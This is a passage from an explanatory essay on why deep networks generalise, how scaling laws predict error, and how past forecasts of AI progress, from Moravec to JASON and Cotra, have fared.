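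However, if the slopes are fixed, the hidden layers hardly change during training, so the network never learns new features. Simon and colleagues report that the theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a network needs. Theorists call this kind of training "lazy". In "rich" training, the starting output is scaled down further, so the parameters have to move more and the hidden layers adapt to the data. Practical networks often train this way, but theorists have solved the equations only for special cases.

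Some results from Zhang and colleagues suggest how much accuracy a method loses by using fixed features. A kernel method that compared raw pixels was wrong on 46% of new CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding a layer of random convolutional filters in front cut its error to 17%, not far above the 14% of the small Inception network without regularisation. Neither kernel method was an infinitely wide version of Inception, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a suitable design can provide much of the benefit before any training, at least on small pictures.

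### A preference for simple solutions

Many researchers believe that training tends to find simple solutions even when complicated ones fit the training data equally well. This has been proved for some simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear functions between them. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. If the strong patterns are real and the weak ones are mostly noise, this order helps the network generalise.

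"Simple" is harder to define for an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues found that small parameters, one possible definition, are a poor guide to performance on new data. They fitted a kernel method to pictures of handwritten digits, first raw and then filtered. The second solution was larger by the usual measure, 390 compared with 220, but its error on new digits was half as large.

Flatness is another candidate explanation. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters hardly raise the error. Its parameters can be specified less precisely, so it takes less space to write down. But Wilson acknowledges that flatness depends on how one writes the parameters, and that one can easily construct flatter solutions that do not generalise better.

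It is also unclear whether the training procedure causes the preference for simple solutions. Many theorists had attributed it to the small random batches used in training. Wilson cites one study in which large networks did nearly as well when every update used the whole training set. In another, researchers drew parameters at random until they fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Simple solutions may just be more common than complicated ones among those that fit.

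Simon and colleagues write that theorists have described the preference precisely only in very specific settings. They list as an open problem whether networks in general minimise some measure of complexity, and if so, which one.

### Compression bounds that give useful numbers

A different kind of bound, related to a framework called PAC-Bayes, depends on the network that training actually finds:

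error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and "bits" is the length of the trained network's description in a code chosen before training. The code can give simple networks shorter descriptions than complicated ones, so a simple network can have a small penalty even if its design also allows complicated solutions.

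AlexNet's 60 million parameters take up about 240 megabytes at 32 bits each. A penalty of ten percentage points with 95% confidence would require describing the trained network in about 4.3 kilobytes, roughly 55,000 times smaller. Researchers have obtained useful bounds for smaller problems. Wilson reports that in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would be wrong on at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 90% for guessing.

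These bounds also distinguish true labels from random ones. It takes about 3.3 bits to record a random choice among ten categories, so a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels must contain about 166,000 bits. The penalty is then about 107%, so the bound gives no guarantee, as it should. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had already found this difference on handwritten digits in 2017, with meaningful bounds for true labels and meaningless ones for random labels.

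So classical statistics can account for the random-label experiment, which is Wilson's main point. But the bounds do not explain why training finds networks that compress so well. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to a smaller size after training than smaller ones do, and calls the reason an open question. The formula also cannot be used before training to predict how well a network will do, because its inputs include the trained network's error and compressed size.

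Litman and Guo's *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that, at practical scale, the penalty becomes meaningful once researchers adapt the code to the course of training. The explanation then depends again on what happens during training, a dependence the bound was supposed to remove.

### Data made of parts

No learning method can work on arbitrary data, so part of the explanation must lie in the data. One idea is that pictures are made of parts, which are made of smaller parts, and that a network's layers can match these levels.

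A toy example shows how much this could help. Consider a picture of eight patches in a row, each with one of ten patterns. There are 100 million such pictures, and if each could belong to any category, a learner would have to see nearly all of them. Now suppose neighbouring patches pair up to form four parts, those parts pair up to form two larger parts, and the two larger parts determine the category. Suppose also that there are ten kinds of part at each level, and that the same rule applies to every pair at a level. Each rule is then a table with 100 entries, and three tables with 300 entries in all are enough to classify all 100 million pictures.

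A learner that compares whole pictures cannot use these rules, but a deep network could in principle learn one table per layer. Convolution, with its shared weights, would help. Simon and colleagues mention models of this kind for both images and text. They also cite proofs for a simpler form of structure, in which the answer depends on only a few combinations of many inputs. Networks that learn features find those combinations and need fewer examples than kernel methods.

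The 300 entries measure only how much there is to learn, not whether training would find the tables. Finding them is hard because the labels name only the whole picture, not its parts. Real photographs are also much messier, with parts that overlap, bend and hide one another. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the open problems. Models of layered data make it plausible that a million photographs could be enough for AlexNet, but they don't provide a way to calculate that number from the photographs themselves.

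### The dispute over how much is understood

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, benign overfitting, double descent and the success of very large networks all follow from one principle. A good model should be able to represent almost anything, but should be biased toward simple solutions that fit the data. Older advice was to forbid complicated solutions altogether.

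To support this, Wilson reproduces the puzzling results with much simpler models. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly. He also trains a Gaussian process, a standard kernel method, on CIFAR-10 pictures with some wrong labels. It fits every label, and its accuracy on new pictures declines gradually as he adds more wrong labels, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues had found in neural networks.

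These examples show convincingly that the phenomena are not unique to neural networks and do not contradict statistics. They explain less about why neural networks are so good at recognising photographs. The polynomial's preference for simple curves comes from a penalty Wilson added. Nobody wrote such a penalty for AlexNet, so we still need to explain where its preference came from and why it suits photographs. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and names feature learning as one way it is distinctive.

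Simon and colleagues take up this question. They call current understanding "primitive" and note that engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. They agree that a preference for simple solutions is probably an important part of the answer, but want to know how training produces that preference. They expect the answer to come from "learning mechanics", a theory of how the parameters change during training, comparable to mechanics in physics.

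One of their best examples is about the size of the training steps. Near the bottom of a valley, the error is roughly ½cw², where w is the distance from the lowest point and c is how sharply the valley curves. A step of size η changes w to (1 − ηc)w. If η is 0.1 and c is 5, each step halves the distance. If c is 25, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so w jumps from side to side and moves further from the lowest point. Steps become unstable when c is greater than 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

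Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpest curvature in typical networks rises to about 2/η, the stability limit for a learning rate of η, and then stays there without causing training to fail. Their experiments used the whole training set for each step. Later work showed that the curvature stops rising because steps that overshoot push the parameters towards flatter regions. Theorists' proofs of why it rises cover only simplified networks.

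Another theoretical result has a practical use. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider, so finding it for a large model takes a lot of computation. Greg Yang and colleagues used the theory of infinitely wide networks to work out how to scale the starting weights and step sizes with width so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Engineers can then tune a small network and use the same setting for a large one. But the theory describes networks in the limit of infinite width, and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

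Both examples are successes because a calculation predicted something researchers could measure. However, they mainly concern how training proceeds, and a network can train smoothly but still do badly on new examples. Simon and colleagues also admit that researchers cannot yet reliably derive the exponents of scaling laws from theory in realistic settings.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wilson is right that good performance by very large networks never contradicted statistical theory, but Simon and colleagues are right that showing a result is consistent with a theory is much weaker than deriving the result from it. A theorist in 2011 who knew everything in Wilson's argument could have said that AlexNet might generalise well, but could not have predicted that its top-5 error would be about 16% rather than 26%.

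### Two general accounts from 2026

In May 2026, Litman and Guo published a theory meant to cover rich training too, and to explain benign overfitting, double descent and other effects together. They follow the network's outputs on all its training examples and divide the possible patterns of error into a "signal channel", which training reduces, and a "reservoir", which it leaves unchanged.

The first result is that errors in the reservoir cannot affect any prediction on new data. Training changes predictions only by changing parameters, and these patterns of error never changed the parameters. The result is exact and holds even if the hidden layers change a great deal.

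However, harmless reservoirs cannot by themselves explain why networks do well after memorising noise. The networks in the random-label experiment fitted almost every wrong label. If a network has completely fitted a wrong label, training has removed that error, so the error was in the signal channel, not the reservoir.

The second result addresses noise that the network does fit. A real pattern in the data pushes the parameters in the same direction at every step, while the noise in small random batches pushes them in different directions. After 10,000 steps of equal size, consistent pushes move the parameters 10,000 step lengths, while random ones typically move them about 100. This plausibly explains why real patterns influence the trained network more than noise does, but the proof needs extra assumptions, including that replacing a couple of training examples would hardly change the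 relevant updates.

They also prove that, if the error is the squared difference from the correct answer, the changes in a network's outputs on training examples exactly determine the changes on new ones. In an experiment, the calculated changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones, though the relative error was 16.5%. The network was far from the lazy regime, since its kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size. But the formula uses measurements made throughout training, so it can only describe a run after it has finished. The exact result also does not hold for the measure of error used to train most classifiers.

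Litman and Guo turned the theory into a training rule, which gives it a practical test. The rule changes a parameter only if the examples in a batch agree enough about the direction:

(average push)² > variance of the pushes / (batch size − 1)

With a batch of five and a variance of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.05. An average push of 0.3 passes, because its square is 0.09, but a push of 0.1 does not. They tried versions of the rule on three problems:

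| Network and task | Standard training | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, division in modular arithmetic: steps to 95% accuracy on new problems | 29,450 | 5,950 |
| Network solving a physics equation from noisy data: steps to a set accuracy | 2.4 times as many | 1 |
| Language model with half a billion parameters, trained on preferences between answers, 30% of them reversed: final accuracy | 56.6% | 64.1% |

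The second row gives only the ratio. The arithmetic task is a well-known case of "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new ones right only much later. The results are encouraging, but the tasks are small, none involves recognising photographs, and in two of them the researchers added the noise on purpose. A rule can also work for reasons other than the theory behind it, and ignoring inconsistent pushes is sensible under almost any theory.

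Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, take the opposite approach and leave out training altogether. They imagine choosing a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the training data. Nobody could do this in practice for a large network, but it removes any help from a clever training procedure. They prove that the chosen network will still generalise if a much smaller network could explain the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most about:

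(w × d × W × D) / n

The large network has D layers of W units, and the small one has d layers of w units. If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 20 and d is 3, the top line is 600,000. The large network has about 10 million parameters, and classical bounds would use at least that number.

The proof compares volumes of parameter space. A vast number of parameter settings make the large network give the same answers as the small one, because most of the large network's units are then unnecessary and their parameters can take many values without changing the answers. Once there are enough training examples, networks that fit them but get new examples wrong take up much less of that space. This supports the idea that networks learn simple solutions partly because more parameter settings produce them.

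The result still falls far short of explaining AlexNet. The constant that the formula leaves out grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of the size AlexNet used has about 150,000. For ImageNet, the bound would almost certainly be as uninformative as the classical one. Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, but the error can then be as large as the width of the network times the share of wrong labels. With 1,000 units per layer, this bound is informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

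The theorem also assumes that a small network can explain the data. For photographs, that assumption is much of what needs explaining. If such a network exists, AlexNet succeeded partly because of regularities in the photographs, and theorists would have to study those as closely as they have studied training.

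## Scaling laws as a basis for prediction

Nobody could have calculated AlexNet's error from theory, but engineers can often estimate a large network's error without a theory. They train several small networks of the same kind, plot the errors and extend the curve. This works because the errors tend to follow a simple formula:

error = c + a × n^(−b)

The scale, n, can be the number of training examples, the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. The floor, c, is the irreducible error, which would remain at any scale, for example because some test labels are wrong. The constant a sets the size of the remaining, reducible error, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as n grows. The reducible error follows a power law, so multiplying n by ten always divides it by the same number. It forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers estimate a,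 b and c by fitting the formula to measurements.

### Images and speech

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported the first broad test, which used about 50 years of GPU time at the Chinese company Baidu. The team cut standard training sets into pieces, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best network for each piece. On ImageNet, the pieces ranged from one photograph per category to 800. With fewer than about 25 per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Above that, the error fell along a power law. None of the tasks came close to its error floor, so the curves in this table leave out c.

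| Task | Measure of error | Exponent b | Error left after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 33% |
| Naming objects in photographs | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 49% |
| Transcribing speech | Character errors | 0.299 | 50% |
| Translating German into English | Word-piece errors | 0.128 | 74% |
| Predicting the next character of a text | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 81% |
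| Predicting the next word of a text | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 86% |

The first two rows describe the same networks and the same photographs. Ten times more data would cut the top-5 error by two-thirds but the top-1 error by only half, so even on one benchmark the forecast rate of progress depends on which error is measured.

For speech, the team trained two quite different network designs on up to 11,940 hours of recordings and found nearly identical exponents. The network also had to be large enough to use the data. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860.

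Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and network size into one formula:

error = c + A × n^(−α) + B × m^(−β)

In this version, n is the number of training examples and m is the number of parameters. The full version adds a correction for networks so small that they do no better than chance. If the data term is 6 percentage points, the size term 2 and the floor 2, the total error is 10%. Even an infinitely large network would remove only the size term, leaving an error of 8%, so the engineer should collect more photographs instead.

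Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it only to small cases. On ImageNet, these were networks with at most a sixteenth of ResNet-50's parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the photographs. The predicted errors for larger cases differed from the measured ones by 4.5% on average, which is about one percentage point for a network with an error of 24%. The largest case needed 128 times as much computation as the largest one in the fit, so this is good evidence that small experiments can replace some large ones. The test was easier than a real forecast, though, because they chose the formula after studying how error changed across the whole range of sizes. They also varied only the width of the network and the amount of data.

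In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google went much further, training networks with up to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. The networks cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language transformer processes words. Error followed a power law in training computation over a more than hundredfold range, but the curve flattened at both ends. The smallest networks did better than the power law predicted, since even a trivial program is sometimes right. The largest did worse, which Zhai and colleagues took as a sign that error has a floor above zero.

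Label errors probably account for part of that floor. The best network from Zhai and colleagues reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy, 1.9 points more than an earlier Google network, but its lead was only 0.09 points on the labels corrected by Beyer and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues warn that their curve may not hold at larger scales or for other kinds of network. The curve also covers a narrower range than the curves for language. According to *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, the largest earlier vision network of this type had 4 billion parameters in 2023, when language models had more than 100 billion.

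### Language models and the cost of halving an error

The usual measure of a language model's error is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If p is 0.5, the error for that word is 0.69, and if p is 0.1, it is 2.3. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls as a power law in parameters, data and computation. Zhai and colleagues note that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, followed from those curves. Lavie and colleagues call the pattern remarkably consistent, but caution that the exponents need not be universal, unlike the constants of physics.

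The growth in scale needed to reduce error depends heavily on the exponent b. Halving the reducible error means halving n^(−b), so the scale n must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b). With an exponent of 0.35, which Hestness and colleagues measured for cross-entropy on ImageNet, that factor is 2^2.86, or about 7.2. With an exponent of 0.1, close to their value for predicting characters, it is 2^10, or 1,024.

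| Reducible error | Data needed if b = 0.35 | Data needed if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 7.2 times | 1,024 times |
| One quarter | 52 times | about 1 million times |
| One eighth | 380 times | about 1 billion times |

Starting from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the first halving would take about 9 million with the larger exponent and 1.2 billion with the smaller one.

The same arithmetic can be used to forecast dates, but the results are sensitive to small errors in the exponent. With training computation growing about fivefold a year, the reducible error would halve every 15 months if the exponent for computation were 0.35, but would take more than four years to halve if it were 0.1.

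### What an extended curve can predict

Scaling laws are well supported only for predicting the error of a larger network of the same kind, trained on more of the same data and tested on the same benchmark. Even then, the level at which error stops falling is hard to estimate before the curve flattens. Here are two invented curves that agree at a starting point and again at 7.2 times as much data.

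| Data | Floor of 3%, b = 0.35 | No floor, b = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2.7× | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 7.2× | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 52× | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 380× | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The two curves are hard to distinguish using measurements up to 7.2×, because training the same network twice can easily change its error by 0.1 points. At 380×, however, one curve predicts over 40% more errors than the other.

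A scaling curve does not predict the effect of new methods. Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the whole line but did not make it steeper, and they knew of nothing that did. If that holds, a better design is equivalent to a fixed multiple of the data. Removing a fifth of the reducible error has the same effect as using 1.9 times as much data when b is 0.35, but 9.3 times as much when b is 0.1, so the same improvement replaces more data where scaling is slower. The transformer may be an important exception. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, its advantage over older language networks grew with the size of the training run, which means that its line was steeper. Hestness and colleagues tested only earlier designs, so a forecast made in 2017 by extending their language curves could not have included the transformer's effect.

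A lower error is also weak evidence that a system will be useful. The Thai clinics had trouble with dim rooms and slow connections, and a curve fitted to error on clear photographs of retinas could not have predicted either problem.

### From smooth error to task scores

People who pay for a model usually want to know whether it can add numbers or name an object, not what its cross-entropy is. Scores on those tasks often change less regularly with scale than cross-entropy does.

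*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

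A simple example reproduces their argument. Suppose a task has ten-digit answers, and an answer counts as correct only if all ten digits are right. Suppose also that a model's error rate on each digit halves with every tenfold increase in scale, and that errors on different digits are independent.

| Scale | Error per digit | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
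| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 78% |

The error per digit follows a perfect power law. But on a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would probably get none or one right, so the task would look impossible until the models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues also made vision networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a suitable metric.

Their reply convincingly explains many of the jumps, but "mirage" is too strong a word when someone needs the whole answer to be right. A calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless, so the rise from 0.6% to 78% in fully correct answers is real progress. Forecasters can use the argument to anticipate such a rise by measuring the error per digit. That requires knowing which smaller errors add up to a failure, which is obvious for sums but much less obvious for a medical diagnosis.

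Better scores also do not remove all the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites two later studies on this point, along with tasks on which larger models do worse and tasks on which scores fall and then rise as models grow.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing results to see how often task performance, after a suitable transformation, followed a straight line as the model's cross-entropy fell. The fit was close in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. Some of the other 61% may follow a curve of another shape and so still be predictable, but a forecaster would have to know that shape in advance. These results give little reason to assume a straight line for a new task.

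Prediction is more promising when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which models with the same cross-entropy had about the same abilities, even if they differed in size or design. This held only among models trained on the same data. Developers often change their data from one model to the next, so the result doesn't apply to many of the cases that forecasters care about.

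Vision results show what can happen when the data differ. ObjectNet is a test of household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places. Zhai and colleagues list these top-1 accuracies:

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| BiT-L (Google) | 87.5% | 58.7% |
| Noisy Student (Google) | 88.3% | 68.5% |
| Zhai and colleagues' largest | 90.45% | 70.5% |

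BiT-L and Noisy Student are less than a point apart on ImageNet but almost ten points apart on ObjectNet. CLIP scores lowest of the four networks on ImageNet and highest on ObjectNet. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures and did not fine-tune it on ImageNet, which Zhai and colleagues think probably helped. Even a perfect forecast of all four ImageNet scores would have given the wrong ranking on ObjectNet, which tests the same skill.

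### A projection from 2020

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued from a scaling curve that progress would soon become too expensive. They examined 1,058 papers on image recognition and other tasks and related each network's error to the computation it used. On ImageNet, computation grew roughly with the ninth power of 1/error, so halving the error took about 512 (2⁹) times as much computation.

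They compared this with a theoretical best case. In statistics, error typically shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the network must grow in step with the data, it also needs four times as many parameters. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises 16-fold, the fourth power of the twofold improvement.

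The best top-1 error at the time was 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues calculated that reaching 5% would require about 100,000 times more computation and cost about $100 billion, while reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰. They gave these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not because they expected anyone to spend that much.

The projection was extremely uncertain. The 95% interval for the exponent of nine ran from 7 to 13.9, so reaching a 5% error could take anywhere from 340 to 107,000 times as much computation. The published factor of 100,000 comes from a second measure, based on the hardware each team had used, with an exponent of about 14. An exponential curve fitted the past results about equally well and gave a cost of $10¹⁹ for the same target, 100 million times the power law's estimate. The published networks also differed in design and tuning, and computation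 explained only 43% of the variation in their performance, so the fit is much weaker evidence than an experiment in which one team varies only the scale.

Six years later, the projection looks correct at first sight. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a ranking that may be incomplete, lists a best top-1 accuracy of 91.0%. The error is still 9%, and no model is known to have reached 5%.

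But the formula that Thompson and colleagues used sets no lower limit on error, so it implies that more computation could remove every error. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation photographs and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. That is far more than earlier checks had found, probably in part because they revised the category definitions and checked similar species carefully. If they are right, a system that made no mistakes would score at most 88% on the original labels. A network that scores 91% must then match a wrong label on at least 3% of the photographs. Reaching an error of 5% on those labels would mostly have shown that a network had learned the labellers' mistakes.

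With better labels, the best network in the audit by Shankar and colleagues had already passed the target of 95% accuracy in 2020, the year of the projection. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models also exceed 95% on newer label sets. Thompson and colleagues were right about the official score, but faulty labels probably explain the stall better than the price of computation does.

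The broader warning about cost has fared worse. Thompson and colleagues put the computation for a 5% error at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4 took about a twentieth of that in 2025, because companies were willing to spend far more than in 2020. The paper estimates that three years of better algorithms are equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation, so five years would be equivalent to about a 46-fold increase. With those better algorithms, a training run of Grok 4's size would have been enough on paper to reach the 5% error, if a company had used it for image classification. Thompson and colleagues did say that progress would need much more efficient methods, which arrived, but they were wrong to treat a large multiple of the 2020 budget as out of reach.

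### Where the exponents come from

With a theory that gave the exponent, a forecaster could calculate the slope of the curve before training any networks. Before 2017, theorists had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1. The value 0.5 is the square-root rule in Thompson and colleagues' best case. Hestness and colleagues tried to reproduce the predicted exponents, but the ones they measured were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent for top-5 error on photographs was close to 0.5, but the exponent for the same networks' top-1 error was not, so the match was probably a coincidence.

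Later explanations started from the measured power laws. One compares learning to filling a space with examples until every new picture has a similar one nearby. In a space of d dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest example takes 2^d times as many examples. If the error is proportional to that distance, the exponent is 1/d, or 0.1 for ten dimensions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) developed this idea. But researchers have to estimate the number of dimensions for photographs from the data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that theories of this kind account for the power law but not for the floor.

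Another explanation relies on the fact that some patterns are common and most are rare. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^(−1.5), and a network learns a pattern once it has seen it about once. With a million examples, it learns roughly the 10,000 most common patterns. With 8 million, it learns 40,000. The patterns it has not learned then make up half as large a share of new cases as before, so eight times more data halves the error. In general, if the frequency falls as k^(−t), the exponent is:

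b = (t − 1) / t

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives this formula and compares it with experiments.

| t | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

The agreement is close, although every measured value is slightly above the prediction. The evenly spaced values of t suggest that the researchers chose them and built the data to match. If so, the experiment shows that the reasoning works when its assumptions hold, but not that photographs or speech satisfy those assumptions.

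Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for the amount of training data from only two measurements of real text: how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens as the distance between them grows, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict as more of the preceding text is known. They report a close match with models they trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and say that no earlier theory had achieved this for a modern language model. The formula has no adjustable constants, so the comparison is a serious test regardless of whether the calculation or the training came first. However, it covers only small-scale training on text, and nobody has yet shown that a similar calculation works for photographs.

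Theorists also disagree about whether the data determine the exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) calls the view that they do mainstream, but proposes instead that general features of networks, such as the final calculation that turns outputs into probabilities, fix the exponent, while the data mainly affect the constant a. The measurements from 2017 seem to count against a single exponent for everything, since the same kind of error gave 0.35 for photographs and 0.066 for words. However, the hypothesis allows different classes of problem to have different exponents, and photographs and text could belong to different classes. Researchers could test the two views by changing the statistics of the training data and checking whether the slope of the curve changes or only its height.

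None of this work clearly predicted the right exponent for a practical network before anyone had measured it. Even a correct exponent would give only the rate of improvement. To predict that a network will have an error of 5%, a forecaster also needs a and c, and the only reliable way to get those is still to train smaller networks and fit the curve.

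## How past forecasts turned out

Scaling curves are a recent tool. Before them, forecasters estimated when machines would see or think as well as people by extrapolating the fall in the price of computing power, drawing lessons from the latest results or asking experts. Many of the dates they predicted have now passed.

### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the eye. In a 1998 essay, he estimated that a computer doing a billion instructions a second could match the retina, which picks out edges and movement before the image reaches the brain. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied the two:

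10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second for a whole brain

In 2009 he expected a machine of that power to cost $1,000 sometime between 2029 and 2039, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project.

Moravec's price forecast is roughly on course. At the H100's 2025 price and theoretical top speed, $1,000 bought about 40% of the computing power he specified. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy the full amount around 2028, slightly earlier than he forecast, though GPU operations are not quite the same as the instructions he had in mind.

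Moravec's numbers are much less useful for predicting when machines would gain particular abilities. Ordinary desktop computers reached a billion instructions a second around 2000, but no program was good at naming objects in photographs until 2012. Naming objects takes more processing than the retina does, and the estimate also covers only running a vision system, not training it. At a billion operations a second, training AlexNet would have taken almost 15 years.

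The whole-brain figure has the same weakness. Muehlhauser cites a 2015 calculation by AI Impacts that, by Moravec's method, brain-equivalent computing already cost only about $3 an hour. At the time, no machine could do most human jobs at any price. Anyone who assumed that the hardware was enough would have predicted such machines at least a decade too early.

Muehlhauser gave such extrapolations very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and brains work differently from computers. Better algorithms can also make up for weak hardware, and more hardware for crude algorithms, so no fixed amount of computing power corresponds to a given ability. Most of the AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the bottleneck, but every correction for this he had seen was a guess. The published extrapolations he lists put the key date anywhere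 from 2019 to 2087.

He also cites a review of past technology forecasts that found trend extrapolation more accurate than expert judgement. The two points are compatible because the price of computing followed a long trend that Moravec could extend, but nobody had a trend that linked computing power to ability.

Muehlhauser gave 70% odds that a machine able to do most human jobs was between 10 and 120 years away. He was confident that it would not arrive within the first ten years, which ended in 2026, and he was right. The standard he had suggested was 95% of the occupations in US labour statistics, and many of those involve physical work that no robot can yet do.

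Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, built a 2020 model known as "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, meaning one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model also estimated when a developer could afford that computation as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. It gave an even chance of such a system by about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks public AI forecasts, lists her as best known for the model and these shorter timelines.

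Neither date has arrived, so nobody can score the model yet. The revision shows only that Cotra came to think her first date was about ten years too late. Her approach is better than Moravec's because it includes training, budgets and algorithms. But it still depends on a guess about how much computation is enough, and her estimates of that number ranged over many orders of magnitude.

### Lessons drawn from the perception results

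In the summary of its January 2017 report, JASON claimed that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical, and that they were "limited less by technology than by policy". It was more careful in a later chapter, where it described performance as only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions and expected driver assistance rather than full autonomy. It also warned that self-driving military vehicles would take at least a decade of hard work. The difficulty was the number of slightly unusual situations, such as old lane markings next to new ones, snow, or a windblown rubbish bin.

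The later chapter's forecast was better. Arizona had welcomed self-driving tests since 2015, so policy was hardly the main obstacle there. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the state, and federal investigators found that its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Waymo, the leading company, did not open rides without a safety driver to the general public in Phoenix until October 2020, and it has since expanded city by city. JASON's claim was almost four years too early if "practical" means a taxi service in a mapped area, and it is still premature after more than nine years if the word means a car that can replace a driver almost anywhere.

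JASON made the opposite mistake about general intelligence, underestimating the effect of deep learning. The panel wrote that the new methods "may impact AGI only modestly", because progress was coming one field at a time, and advised the Pentagon to keep its funding for AGI research modest. Developers then built general-purpose multimodal models from the same ingredients: back-propagation, GPUs and very large datasets. People still dispute whether any of these models counts as AGI, but the effect on the search for it has been more than modest. The forecast was too cautious, but because JASON wrote "may" and gave no date, the error can't be measured in years.

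The panel was more accurate about the economics of research. It found that, increasingly, only large organisations with big datasets and many GPUs could do cutting-edge work. The cost of leading training runs has since grown about 3.5-fold a year.

Also in January 2017, Sarah Constantin, a mathematician, compared trends in several fields before and after deep learning arrived. She found clear jumps in image and speech recognition, but none in strategy games or in most language tasks, and suggested that deep learning might work best on sensory data. She saw no evidence that the algorithms of the time would lead to general AI in the near future.

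This was a fair description of the evidence but a misleading guide to the next decade, because language became the basis of general-purpose models. Researchers invented the transformer later in 2017, and she could not have predicted it from any trend in her data.

Constantin also withdrew her claim that progress in image recognition was slowing down, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and gains measured in percentage points must eventually shrink. The winning ImageNet error rate fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012 and by only 3.1 in 2015, but the 2015 reduction was larger as a share of the previous year's error rate, at 46% compared with 36% in 2012.

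In December 2017, François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a popular neural-network library, similarly wrote that for problems such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus (2018) opened *Deep Learning*, a critical review, with this remark and argued that the technique might be "approaching a wall".

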